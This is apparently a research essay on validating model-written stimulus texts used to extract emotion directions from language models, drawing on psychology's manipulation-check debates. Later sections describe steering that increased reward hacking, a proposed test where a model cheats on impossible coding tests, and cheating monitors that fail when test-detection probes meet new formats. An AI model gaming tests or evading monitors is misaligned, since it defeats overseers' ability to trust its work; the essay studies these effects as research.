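A hundred topics with one story each give an error of 4/100 + 6/100 = 0.10. Ten topics with ten stories each give 4/10 + 6/100 = 0.46 for the same number of stories. With only ten topics, the error can't fall below 0.40, however many stories are written. The original emotion protocol, with 100 topics and 12 stories for each, gives 0.045, so writing twelve times as many stories only about halves the error from one story per topic.

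The same calculation can include writers. If habits specific to one writer and one concept have a variance of 2, the error variance for a single writer with a hundred topics and one story each is 2.10. If four writers divide the same hundred topics among them, it falls to 2/4 + 0.10 = 0.60. With these numbers, adding three writers reduces the error far more than any number of extra stories from the first writer would.

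### Language models as raters

People can't rate every story in the largest sets. If a rater needs 45 seconds per story, 20 ratings for each of the 205,200 emotion stories would take 51,300 hours. Rating a sample of 20 stories for each of six emotions would take 30 hours. Language models could rate all of the stories, and researchers already use them to produce norms. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), which examines the question for metaphors, cites machine-generated estimates of valence and arousal for over 100,000 Spanish words.

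Methods for estimating a word's emotional ratings predate language models. Warriner and colleagues describe one by Bestgen and Vincze that uses the ratings of words with similar patterns of use. Its estimates correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence but only 0.56 for arousal.

*Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on normed words and pictures. For OASIS, an open collection of pictures, the model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal. The arousal correlation is slightly higher than the 0.76 between the two sets of human arousal ratings for words, although words and pictures may not be comparable. Newer models may match human ratings more closely.

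A high overall correlation with people's ratings doesn't guarantee that a model can rate arousal independently of valence. In the IAPS averages, valence explained 34% of the variance in arousal, so a rater who knew only how pleasant or unpleasant each picture was could reach a correlation of √0.34 = 0.58. Plotted against valence, GPT-4o's arousal ratings formed a V similar to people's, but both accurate ratings and ratings partly guessed from valence would do this. Comparing GPT-4o's arousal ratings with people's among items of equal valence would distinguish the two.

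Correlations also fall when the items are more alike. A picture collection ranges from mugs to mutilated bodies, while a set of fear stories covers a small part of the arousal scale. If true arousal varies half as much among the stories and the model's errors stay the same size, a correlation of 0.81 falls to about 0.57. A model that can tell terror from boredom could therefore still be poor at choosing fear stories of equal intensity.

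GPT-4o's answers were also more uniform than people's, so a small spread among a hundred ratings from one model doesn't mean that a hundred readers would agree. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero can remove the spread altogether. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) does this, giving models the same questions as the human raters and collecting two estimates per word. The results are reproducible but can't be used to identify texts that divide readers.

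Correlation also doesn't show whether a model and people use the rating scale the same way. If a model rates every text one point too high, its correlation with people is unaffected, but its ratings can't be mixed with human ones. A researcher who matched model-rated stories to human-rated comparison texts on arousal would introduce a one-point difference between them. The same raters should therefore judge both sides of a stimulus set.

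The published tests may also overestimate how well models would rate new stories. ANEW and similar norms have been public for years, so a model may have learned some of the ratings in training, but it can't have learned ratings for stories written afterward. A model rating its own stories will also probably rate a scene as intense when it contains the signs of intense fear that the model habitually writes, whether or not human readers find the scene intense. Collecting human ratings for a random sample of the stories would help check for both problems.

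## Mood induction and the dispute over manipulation checks

Ratings collected in advance describe how people usually respond to a stimulus. They can't show whether a sad film made the participants in a particular experiment sad, so psychologists often add a manipulation check, which measures whether a treatment produced the intended difference. Without a check, they have to assume the film worked, much as researchers who extract emotion directions from stories assume that a model told to write desperate stories has done so. Psychologists disagree about how much a check establishes and whether it can spoil the experiment.

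### Ways of inducing a mood

*A laboratory task for induction of mood states* (Velten, 1968) introduced one of the standard procedures for inducing a mood. Participants read 60 statements about themselves that suggest an elated or a depressed mood, and try to feel that mood. Some of the depressive statements also mention poor concentration, bodily symptoms or suicide. If the experiment then measures memory, people who have just read that they can't concentrate may do worse without being any sadder. Later researchers wrote a list of 25 statements without this content. The original list had the same kind of confound as a generated stimulus set, because its elated and depressive statements differed in subject matter as well as mood.

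Other procedures use music, imagined scenes, memories, gifts or false reports of success and failure, and many use films or stories. *Relative effectiveness and validity of mood induction procedures* (Westermann, Spies and colleagues, 1996) combined 250 effects from 11 procedures in adults without a clinical diagnosis. Films and stories worked best for both positive and negative moods. Negative moods were generally easier to induce, perhaps because most volunteers arrive in a fairly good mood. Films and stories are hard to control, though, because two clips differ in characters, setting and lighting as well as in emotion.

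*The Manipulation of Affect* (Joseph et al., 2020) covered 874 samples with 53,509 participants and found an average effect of 1.32 standard deviations. If we treat this as the difference between two normally distributed groups of equal spread, a random person from the induced group would show more of the intended mood than a random person from the comparison group about 82% of the time.

A mood induction can work on average even when many participants don't respond. Clark, in *On the induction of depressed mood in the laboratory*, puts the share who don't respond to Velten's procedure at 30% to 50%. This weakens any test of the mood's effects. If sadness lowers a memory score by 5 points and the induction works on 60% of participants, the treated group averages only 3 points below the comparison group. *On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* distinguishes the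 effect of the internal state from the effect of the treatment meant to produce it. Dividing 3 by 0.6 recovers the 5 points, but only if the treatment affects memory through sadness alone. Velten's statements about concentration would violate that condition.

Excluding people who didn't respond to the mood induction gives up the benefit of random assignment. In the 1950s, Schachter threatened participants with electric shocks to test whether anxious people prefer to wait with others. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, recount that the threat did not reliably raise anxiety in the follow-up experiments. The relationship between anxiety and preferring company was not significant when Schachter compared the assigned groups, but it became significant when he regrouped participants by how anxious they said they were. But people who report more anxiety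 may also be more sociable, or more willing to admit to wanting company. Xing and colleagues' filter for recognisable stories has the same drawback.

### Reporting the mood that seems to be wanted

People who watch a sad film and then rate their sadness can guess the expected answer. Psychologists call the cues that reveal it demand characteristics. Velten's procedure is especially vulnerable to them because its statements make the intended mood obvious. People may also underreport a mood, since some who are frightened don't want to admit it.

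To estimate how much participants simply report the mood they think is intended, researchers can ask a second group to act as if they had gone through the induction. Any response this group can reproduce is weak evidence of a real mood. Another method is to show everyone the same pictures and music but ask only half of the participants to actively appraise each picture. Both halves can guess the intended mood from the material, so guessing alone is unlikely to explain a difference in the moods they report. This reasoning fails if the instruction to appraise the pictures also hints at the intended mood.

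Researchers can also use measures that are hard to fake. According to Clark, Velten's depressive statements mimic the effects of naturally depressed mood on a wide range of variables, some of which participants probably couldn't fake. The procedure must therefore do more than elicit compliant answers, at least in the people who respond to it. Researchers still can't tell from this how much of any one rating is due to compliance.

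Heart rate, skin conductance and similar measures avoid the rating scale, but they are poor at identifying the emotion. A racing heart can accompany fear, anger or excitement. Behaviour is ambiguous too. Hauser and colleagues note that keeping one's distance from someone could mean shyness or hostility, but they argue that rating scales also have several meanings, so ambiguity is no reason to prefer rating scales.

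### Treatments that raise several emotions

In 1995, Gross and Levenson published a set of films chosen to elicit specific emotions. Sato, Noguchi and Yoshikawa, in *Emotion Elicitation Effect of Films in a Japanese Sample*, showed eight such films to 31 participants, who rated their experience on 16 scales for separate emotions and two for general dimensions. The films raised their target emotions, but some raised others too, which a single scale for the target emotion would not have shown.

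Suppose a film raises sadness by 5 points and anger by 3, and the harshness of a participant's later judgements rises by 0.1 for each point of sadness and 0.3 for each point of anger. The film then raises harshness by 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. A manipulation check on sadness would clearly succeed, even though nearly two thirds of the effect comes from anger.

Gruijters (2022) argues in *Making inferential leaps* that a positive manipulation check does not strengthen a causal conclusion, and that researchers should instead assess whether the treatment changes only the intended state. *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* (2024) similarly recommends measuring possible confounds alongside the target.

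However, no list of possible confounds is complete, and researchers can only measure the ones they think of. Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager (2021), in *Quo Vadis, Methodology?*, discuss experiments in which thinking about a funeral or one's own death makes people more politically conservative. A check could easily confirm that the participants were thinking about death. But the cause may be a broader sense of incompleteness, because interrupting people in the middle of a task, or reminding new students that they are far from graduating, may produce a similar shift. Scales for sadness and anger wouldn't have revealed this.

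### How a check can change the result

More than 75% of social psychologists surveyed at an international meeting called a manipulation check necessary in a well-designed laboratory experiment. Hauser and colleagues disagree, arguing that asking participants about their feelings can change whatever the researcher measures next.

Their examples show that a manipulation check can either remove an effect or produce one. Keltner, Locke and Audrain found that inducing sorrow lowered people's satisfaction with their lives, but not when participants first described their feelings. Describing them apparently led people to attribute the sorrow to the induction instead of to their lives. Kühnen found that the ease of recalling something affected later judgements only if participants had first rated how easy it was. Kassam and Mendes found that having to rate their anger also changed people's cardiovascular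 response to a provocation.

A well-known dispute concerns an experiment in which holding a pen between the teeth, which forces a smile, made cartoons seem funnier. Several laboratories jointly repeated the experiment, adding a camera to verify that participants followed the instructions, and found no effect. One of the original researchers suggested that the camera had made people self-conscious. Noah, Schul and Mayo then ran the experiment with and without a camera. They found the effect only without it, but the difference in effect between the two versions was not statistically significant, so the dispute continued.

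That outcome is common because such differences are hard to detect. To test whether a check alters a treatment effect, a researcher needs four groups, treated and untreated, each with and without the check. Let N be the total number of participants and σ² the variance of the outcome. With two equal groups, the variance of the estimated treatment effect is 4σ²/N. With four equal groups, the variance of the difference between the two treatment effects is 16σ²/N, so its standard error is twice as large. If the check halves the treatment effect, the difference is half the size of the original effect, and detecting it as reliably takes 16 times as many participants. Few researchers can recruit that many, so many published experiments may have included a check that interfered without anyone being able to notice.

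Moving the check to the end keeps it from affecting the outcome, but by then people may have forgotten how they felt, or may infer it from what they did. For example, someone who has just punished an opponent may conclude that they must have been angry.

Hauser and colleagues therefore prefer a pilot study, in which a separate sample receives the treatment and then answers the questions. The pilot sample should resemble the main experiment's participants and take part shortly before them, because the meaning of materials changes over time. The drawback is that if the main experiment finds nothing, the researcher can't tell whether the hypothesis was wrong or the treatment failed that day.

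### The case for better checks

Fiedler and colleagues accept that an obvious check can interfere with an experiment, but object to leaving checks out for that reason. They consider a check logically necessary, because a prediction about the effects of sadness applies only if the participants were sad. They recommend checks that participants don't recognise as such. In an unpublished experiment from their laboratory, participants searched a puzzle for words related to hopes or dangers. The researchers used this task to check whether the treatment had made participants focus on one or the other.

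The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Hauser and colleagues don't want to abandon checks, and Fiedler and colleagues allow them in a pilot study, in extra groups or in only one of a series of experiments.

Fiedler and colleagues also describe the value of evidence in Bayesian terms. A result supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The table applies this to three checks on whether a film made a participant sad. The probabilities are invented, and the prior odds are even.

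| Check | Chance of passing if sad | Chance of passing if not sad | Ratio | Chance that someone who passes is sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers the plot | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Reports sadness when the purpose is obvious | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Shows a response that is hard to fake | 70% | 10% | 7 | 88% |

The hard-to-fake check misses 30% of the sad participants but is still by far the most informative.

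Published experiments rarely include checks of that quality. *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology* (Chester and Lasko, 2021) examined 348 manipulations from a leading journal and found that researchers had created most of them for a single study without validating them beforehand. The table compares this survey with the other two.

| Survey | Material | Finding |
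|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | 614 articles from five journals, 2015 to early 2016 | 33% had a check; in 88% of these it was a verbal measure whose position never varied |
| Chester and Lasko | 348 manipulations, 2017 | About 42% had no evidence of validity |
| Fiedler and colleagues | 143 experiments, 2018 | 50% had a check of some kind; 6% tried to rule out unintended effects |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. Hauser and colleagues counted all empirical articles, including those without an experiment, so their 33% is too low an estimate of how often experimenters use checks. Fiedler and colleagues chose a journal section where checks were unusually common, so their 6% is probably high for the field. A manipulation may also have worked even if evidence for it is missing. Chester told VCU News, in *An untested foundation?*, that the validity of these manipulations is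 unknown.

### Checking generated text

The main objection to manipulation checks largely doesn't apply to text. Rating a story doesn't change it, and a model can answer questions about the story in a separate conversation. Even in the same conversation, a later question can't affect the activations for the story, because each activation in a standard language model depends only on the current and earlier tokens.

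The same objection applies when researchers put the question before the token whose activation they use, as with the "I feel:" that ends Tagliabue and colleagues' pain sentences and with Keeman's classification prompt. This resembles measuring a participant's heart rate just after asking about their mood. The equivalent of the four-group design is to extract the direction with and without the added words. This takes far less effort than running the design with people, because the same sentences can appear in both versions.

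A check on the stories is effectively a pilot study, so the advice to use a recent and similar sample also applies. A good result for one model's stories is weak evidence about another's. Qwen2.5-7B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, differed in how well they avoided emotion names.

One unobtrusive check that Hauser and colleagues recommend is having participants write a short essay and then counting, for example, its fearful and angry words. This can work for people because the treatment induces a mood, which then affects a separate essay. It does not work for a generated stimulus set, because the text is itself the treatment and counting its fearful words shows only that the writer used them. Texts would also score higher for using the vocabulary that may be confounded with the emotion.

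The more serious problem is a judge from the same model family as the writer, which may accept the writer's stereotypes of an emotion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 stories convey desperation to human readers and the other 40 contain only its stock signs, such as shaking hands and pleading phone calls. The judge accepts 57 of the 60 and 36 of the 40, so the researcher sees a success rate of 93%. But only 57 of the 93 accepted stories (61%) convey desperation, barely above the 60% before filtering. Running the judge several times would not expose the error, since it would mostly repeat it. Human ratings of even 50 randomly chosen stories probably would, because a sample of that size is large enough to distinguish a true rate of 60% from 93%.

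Demand characteristics can also affect checks on synthetic stories. Asking a model whether a story expresses desperation gives away the intended answer, and models often lean towards agreement. Asking the model to choose among several emotions, without showing it the prompt that produced the story, gives less of a hint. Having it rate the other emotions too can show that the desperate stories express fear or shame just as strongly, which a single question about desperation would miss.

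### Expressed and induced emotion

Even a perfect check on the text shows only what the text expresses. Psychologists face a similar problem when they ask participants to remember an event in which they felt powerless. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* points out that a later question may confirm only that participants recalled such an event, not that they feel powerless now.

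A story can express one emotion and induce a different one in the reader. If a family enjoys a picnic below a dam that the reader knows is about to burst, the characters are content and the reader is afraid. A villain who gloats over a theft expresses joy and may induce disgust. The story prompt in the emotion studies asks for a character who feels the emotion, so the labels describe the character rather than the state of a person who reads the story, let alone that of a model.

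This is not a problem for many purposes, such as detecting frightened characters in text, which requires only accurate labels and good comparison texts. The picnic story would be a useful test because it should score low on a direction that tracks the character's fear and high on one that tracks danger. The Tylenol prompts, in which the user expresses no fear, suggest that some directions respond to more than expressed emotion. But a response to a dangerous dose could mean that the model represents the danger to the user and nothing about its own condition.

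The claim that reading the story puts the model itself into a fearful state needs different evidence, and self-reports are especially weak evidence for it. A frightening story makes words for fear more likely in almost any continuation, including the model's answer when asked how it feels. Training also shapes such answers directly. Tagliabue and colleagues fine-tuned a model to stop denying that it has feelings, which changed its reports but did not show that they had become more accurate.

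Psychologists check mood inductions in people by looking for effects on unrelated tasks. A researcher could likewise give a model a frightening story and then ask it to choose between a safe and a risky investment. More cautious choices would be more informative than a self-report, but the model may only be continuing the story's tone, as its training encourages. Shuffling the story's words would show whether vocabulary alone has the same effect. An equally intense story about triumph would help distinguish fear from arousal.

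Steering experiments provide only part of the missing evidence. Adding the pain direction changed which button a model chose, so the direction can influence behaviour at the strength the researchers used. Reading a painful sentence may move the activations much less. To test whether the sentence affects behaviour through the direction, researchers would have to measure how far it moves the activations along that direction, remove that movement while the model reads, and see whether the model's later choices return to normal. Even if they did, it would still be unclear whether the state should be called pain.

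## A standard for generated stimulus sets, worked through for one emotion

No published guideline seems to cover model-written texts used to extract concept directions. The standard proposed here combines precautions from the cases above with existing advice on datasets, benchmarks and probes. Nobody has yet tried all of it on a real model.

The example is "desperate", one of the 171 emotions in the original story study. According to *AIPsy-Affect*, steering a model with that study's vector for "desperate" increased reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in the grading). The cause could be desperation, agitation or a group of associated words, depending on what else the vector contains.

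### Guidelines to build on

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset come with written answers about who made it, where the items came from, how the makers processed them and whether the raw data still exist. For a stimulus set, such answers would reveal that a filter had deleted half of the stories about one emotion. The template in *Data Cards* (2022) has a field for unsuitable uses. But Gebru and colleagues point out that a datasheet does not demonstrate construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures its intended concept.

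In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53% offered evidence of construct validity. They recommend in a checklist that designers define what they measure, test its components separately, control for unrelated skills, verify generated items and describe any human raters. Most of this also applies to stimulus sets.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives the closest guideline for probes. Suppose a text scores 1 if it has the target property and 0 if it doesn't, plus 0.5 if it has some unwanted property. Texts with the target property then score at least 1 and texts without it score at most 0.5, so the AUC is a perfect 1 even though the unwanted property also raises the score.

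Klein found this problem in probes for whether a restaurant review praises the service. Opinions of the food and the service agreed in 90% of the training reviews. For the Qwen2.5-7B probes statistically tied for the best AUC, changing only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. When food and service were unrelated in training, the same change moved the score by 2% to 28% of the gap for the most accurate probes. Klein advises researchers to name the plausible unwanted properties, measure how much the score depends on each, and, where possible, edit a text so that only that property changes.

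Two other papers add requirements. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, argue that researchers should state in advance what their interpretation of a direction predicts and which alternatives it must rule out. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, shows why one comparison is not enough. Noël put the same tasks inside 36 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair suggested a test and the other suggested ordinary use. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, while directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and the probe's score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, depending on the pair.

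### Defining desperation and its rivals

A researcher needs to define desperation before deciding what to balance. One possible definition is that a character is desperate if they urgently need something, believe that the ordinary ways of getting it have failed, and are ready to do something costly or risky that they would normally refuse. All three conditions are part of desperation, and so is unpleasantness.

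Arousal is a harder case. According to Barenholtz, the original study's example for "desperate" is an unemployed man who faces arrest and whose wife has left him. He might be pacing the room or sitting very still at the kitchen table. This definition therefore treats arousal as something that often accompanies desperation, not as part of it. A researcher who disagrees would need different comparison texts.

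The next step is to list what else could produce the same direction.

| Rival explanation | Texts or test that address it |
|---|---|
| Any unpleasant state | Calm, unpleasant texts, such as stories about gloom |
| Arousal | Intense, pleasant texts, and stories of quiet desperation |
| Fear | Stories about fear that the researcher uses only for testing |
| High stakes | A surgeon in a difficult operation that is going to plan |
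| Debt, illness or crime | The same topics for every emotion |
| Stock phrases about begging or shaking hands | A second writing model and a word-vector baseline |
| Length, genre or point of view | The same lengths, genres and points of view for every emotion |

### Writing the texts

Each topic needs six versions. For Marek, who owed his landlord rent in the earlier invented passage, they could be:

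- **Desperate and agitated:** he begs the pawnshop clerk to take his watch, his hands shaking.
- **Desperate and quiet:** he lays the watch on the counter, says he will take whatever the clerk offers, and asks only to have the money today.
- **Intense and unpleasant:** he learns that the landlord has kept his deposit, and shouts at him.
- **Calm and unpleasant:** he has paid the rent, but he eats alone and lets the phone ring.
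- **Intense and pleasant:** the clerk tells him the ring is worth a year's rent.
- **Calm and pleasant:** he pays the rent and waters the plants.

The two desperate versions are meant to avoid the arousal imbalance that probably affected the pain sentences. With one agitated and one quiet version, the desperate stories should have about the same average arousal as the four comparison versions.

The intense unpleasant version should rotate among several emotions, such as fury, disgust and envy, and the calm one among others, such as gloom, boredom and loneliness. If each version uses only one emotion, the direction will contain a large negative amount of that emotion, as the pain direction probably did with fear. The comparison set leaves out fear and resignation so that the researcher can test the direction on them later. Resignation and desperation also share the belief that ordinary options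 have failed, so subtracting resignation would remove part of the concept of desperation.

The researcher then crosses these six versions with topic, genre, point of view and writer. Two genres (short story and letter), two points of view and two writing models from different companies give 48 texts per topic, or 1,920 across 40 topics. The researcher reserves ten topics for testing, which leaves 480 desperate texts and 960 comparison texts for extraction. Both points of view are natural in a letter, since either the desperate person or a relative describing them can write it.

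The six versions should also have nearly the same number of tokens, say 150 to 165, as counted by the tokenizer of the model that will process them. Language models often miss a requested length, so some texts will need to be regenerated. The emotion should become apparent at about the same place in every text, because otherwise the average over tokens depends on how early it appears.

Before collecting ratings, it's worth training a simple word-count classifier to separate the desperate texts from the others and checking which words it relies on most, because these can reveal confounds that nobody listed. Noël did this with a standard set of test and ordinary prompts. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.993, and words such as "choice" and "choices" showed that it was recognising multiple-choice questions. In the desperate stories, "begged" would be unsurprising, but "rain" or "midnight" would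 point to a habit of the writers.

### Rating the texts before extraction

Readers who haven't been told the intended emotion rate the main character's desperation, fear, anger, sadness, shame and joy, along with valence and arousal. They also rate how natural the text is. When Hollowell checked 300 of the Claude stories, the coding covered cases where the emotion belonged to someone other than the viewpoint character, or where a stronger emotion overshadowed it. Rating several emotions would help detect the second kind. Hollowell did all the coding alone and did not rate valence or arousal, so a story that conveyed the right emotion with too much agitation would have passed.

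Five raters per text are enough to compare groups of texts, but too few to judge the arousal of a single text precisely. If each rating takes 90 seconds, five ratings for each of the 1,920 texts take 240 hours and cost $3,600 at $15 an hour. A language model could do some of the rating, but *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends against using a model's ratings unless researchers have validated the procedure against human ratings.

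The researcher sets the limits in advance. For example, the desperate texts must score at least 3 points higher on desperation than the comparison texts, on a scale from 1 to 9, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in arousal must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. A non-significant difference in arousal is not enough, because even a large difference can fail to reach significance when there are few raters.

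The ratings in this example are invented. For valence, 1 is very unpleasant and 9 very pleasant.

| Texts | Desperation | Fear | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate and agitated | 7.9 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 7.6 |
| Desperate and quiet, first version | 7.4 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Desperate and quiet, rewritten | 6.7 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Intense and unpleasant | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| Calm and unpleasant | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
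| Intense and pleasant | 1.4 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Calm and pleasant | 1.2 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 2.8 |

The first version would have passed a check on the target emotion alone, since readers saw plenty of desperation in both kinds of desperate story. But the writers had failed to make the quiet stories quiet. Although the characters in them no longer begged, they still sweated, paced and stared at the clock. The next table shows the average for the desperate texts minus the average for the comparison texts.

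| Comparison texts | Version | Desperation | Fear | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant only | First | 4.80 | 2.40 | −0.25 | 1.85 |
| Unpleasant only | Repaired | 4.45 | 2.00 | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| All four kinds | First | 5.58 | 3.20 | −2.85 | 1.95 |
| All four kinds | Repaired | 5.23 | 2.80 | −2.75 | 0.30 |

To repair the set, the researcher changes the prompt for the quiet stories so that they show desperation through what the character gives up, without signs of bodily agitation. New raters then judge the rewritten stories. If the arousal difference has a standard deviation of 0.6 across topics, the 95% interval for its mean over 40 topics is about ±0.19. Even the larger repaired difference, 0.30, is then within the limit.

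If one rating point corresponded to one unit of a feature, and the features were perpendicular, the repair would lower the direction's cosine with arousal from 0.33 to 0.04 when the comparison texts are all unpleasant. The cosine with fear would stay at about 0.41, because readers think that desperate characters are also afraid. Real activations won't match the rating scales this neatly, but the ratings do show which confounds to expect. The researcher can report the fear imbalance and test its effect, or add frightened stories to the comparison texts, but then those stories can't also serve as a test.

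Some texts will fail because they convey the wrong emotion or read unnaturally. The writer gets two more attempts at each. If a text still fails, the researcher drops all six versions for that combination of topic, genre, point of view and writer, which keeps the emotions balanced. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of failing, only 53% of the sets of six would be complete without rewrites, compared with 99.4% after up to two rewrites per text. In practice the same topics will tend to fail repeatedly, so the loss after rewrites will be larger. The published documentation should include the number of failures for each emotion and topic.

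### Testing the direction

The researcher uses the extraction topics to choose the layer, the tokens and any denoising, and then keeps those choices fixed. These choices matter. Noël scored the same models with 12 versions of a published procedure, all consistent with its description, and the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores.

**Held-out topics** are the easiest test. If the AUC is much lower on the ten reserved topics than on the others, the direction depends on particular plots. A high AUC is weak evidence, because the writers and genres are still the same.

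**An unseen genre and writer** make the test harder. A third model could write conversations in which a user asks an assistant for help, again in six versions. The most informative comparison here is between quietly desperate users and furious or elated ones, because a direction that mostly represents arousal would score the furious and elated users higher, giving an AUC below 0.5. The researcher also scores stories about terror and resignation. If the terrified characters score as high as the desperate ones, the direction represents fear at least as much as desperation.

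**Edits that change only the agitation** follow Klein's advice. The researcher calms a desperate character without changing the situation, then divides the change in score by the score gap between desperate and comparison texts. A change of half the gap would count strongly against the intended reading. Klein also replaced neutral words with synonyms, which typically moved scores by 1% to 6% of the gap. Edits can change more than intended. When Klein had models add or remove negation in product reviews, two model readers judged that 12% to 22% of the accepted edits had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text. Human raters should therefore confirm that the calmer character is still desperate.

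**A word-vector baseline** uses the same texts and the same subtraction. If averaged word vectors separate the held-out texts as well as the model does, the model's AUC is not evidence of anything beyond vocabulary. A better test changes a number, as in the Tylenol prompts. Marek's rent could be due in two hours or two weeks, and a control sentence could make the same change to when a parcel is due. If the direction responded to both changes, that would count against the intended reading.

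Building the direction against **more than one comparison set** shows which conclusions depend on the subtraction. In the rating example, the direction built against unpleasant texts has a cosine of −0.03 with pleasantness, and the one built against all four kinds of text has a cosine of −0.42. The first is better for telling desperation from other bad states, and the second is better for detecting desperation in ordinary text. The researcher also builds directions for fear, fury and resignation against the same comparison sets and reports every cosine. If desperation looks distinct from fury only when the furious stories are in the comparison set, the distinction comes from the subtraction.

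**Steering** tests whether the direction affects behaviour the way desperation would. Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests, some of which are impossible to pass honestly. The researcher adds the desperation direction and counts how often the model cheats. The researcher then repeats this with directions for fury and elation, built against the same baseline and scaled to the same length, to check whether emotional intensity alone increases cheating. If elation increases cheating as much as desperation does, the effect is not specific to desperation.

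*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) similarly compares the vector for one ethical framework with a matched vector for another on the same score. The researcher can also check whether steering makes the text sound desperate. In *Don't Ask* (2026), an external model judged pairs of responses steered in opposite directions, with accuracy ranging from 63% to 97%.

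Five random directions, the number used in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), are too few to show that an effect is special to the concept direction. In one of the experiments on pain, 22 of 100 random directions did at least as well as the pain direction. If 22% of random directions do that well, a sample of five will include none of them 29% of the time, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the effect is special. The steered model should also still be able to do ordinary tasks. Tagliabue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B answered about 69% of factual questions correctly with or without the pain direction, so the steering had not broken the model.

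Successful steering doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. Li and colleagues studied a direction for good and bad outcomes in a text maze, where a wind carries the player to a reward or a punishment. Adding the direction to Qwen3-4B's activations changed 3.8% of its moves, while eight perpendicular directions of the same length changed at most 1% each. The model moved differently when the game announced a good wind than when it announced a bad one, but removing the direction at the selected layer barely reduced this difference, from 0.313 to 0.303. If removing the desperation direction leaves the amount of cheating under pressure unchanged, the model's ordinary cheating probably doesn't depend on that direction, at least at the layers tested.

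### Objections

Balancing can make the texts unnatural. Few people feel calm and content while a building burns, so a story about someone who does may contain strange explanations that appear nowhere else in the set. Devbunova could turn only some chat messages into benchmark questions, and the rewriting introduced a new artifact. Naturalness ratings help. Dropping topics that don't suit every emotion also helps, but it narrows the range of situations.

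The best safeguard is a test on text that people wrote for other purposes and that readers have labelled for desperation. Unlabelled text is less useful. Hollowell found that the similarity between two emotion vectors predicted how closely their readings rose and fell together on text outside the stimulus set, with a correlation of 0.91. This is little evidence that either vector is named correctly, because vectors that point in nearly the same direction will usually give similar readings on any text.

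Removing arousal may also remove the emotion. In the example, the rewritten quiet stories scored 6.7 for desperation, down from 7.4. Someone who agrees with William James about rage could argue that these characters have only made a cool judgement that they are out of options. The design lets the researcher test this by extracting one direction from the agitated stories and another from the quiet ones, each against comparison texts of similar arousal. A high cosine between the two directions would suggest a common core, but if it is low, using a single name for both would be misleading.

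A direction could pass every test and still contain a confound that nobody thought of. Klein calls such tests "necessary evidence, not construct validity". If all three writing models associate desperation with clocks, for example, changing the writing model will not remove the confound. Van der Ben and colleagues recognise a similar limit in their own study and say that stimuli independent of any model would be a stronger control. Adding more tests also makes it more likely that a good direction will fail one by chance. With 20 independent tests that each fail by chance 5% of the time, that likelihood is 64%. The researcher should therefore decide in advance which few results will determine whether to accept the direction.

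If a direction reliably rises before a model cheats, an engineer can use it as a monitor without knowing whether it represents desperation, time pressure or arousal, but the engineer still needs good evidence about the monitor's errors. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of the sessions in which the model cheats and 5% of the others, and the model cheats in one session in a thousand. Only 1.8% of the flagged sessions will involve cheating. If arousal causes the false alarms, they will be concentrated among excited or upset users. A monitor that relies on a confound can also fail without warning when the confound changes, as probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested did when Devbunova changed the format of the prompts.

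### Minimum requirements and requirements for strong claims

Few projects need every step. A researcher who publishes a direction for others to explore needs far fewer than one who claims that a model represents desperation as distinct from fear and arousal, or that desperation makes the model cheat.

| Step | Minimum for any published direction | Also needed for strong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Constituents and rival explanations | Predictions and failure criteria, stated before extraction |
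| Texts | Two writing models, shared topics, equal lengths, calm-unpleasant and intense-pleasant comparison texts | Quiet and agitated versions, several genres, both points of view |
| Ratings | Blind human ratings of about 50 texts of each kind | Ratings of every text, with differences inside limits set in advance |
| Tests of what the direction detects | Held-out topics, a word-vector baseline, two comparison sets | An unseen genre and writer, related emotions left out of extraction, edits of one property |
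| Tests of effects on behaviour | None, if the researcher makes no claim about behaviour | Steering against equally intense emotions and many random directions, then removal |
| Documentation | Texts, prompts, models, settings and failures for each emotion and topic | Individual ratings and the results of every test, including failed ones |

The smaller set of ratings is enough to detect a serious problem, but not to show that the texts are well balanced. Suppose true arousal varies among texts of the same kind with a standard deviation of 1.2, and individual ratings of a text vary with a standard deviation of 2.3, as they did for words. With 50 texts of each kind and five raters per text, the 95% interval for the difference between desperate and unpleasant texts is about ±0.44. The original difference of 1.85 is much larger than that margin. After the repair, the interval around 0.20 would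 run from −0.24 to 0.64, so the true difference could still be above the limit.

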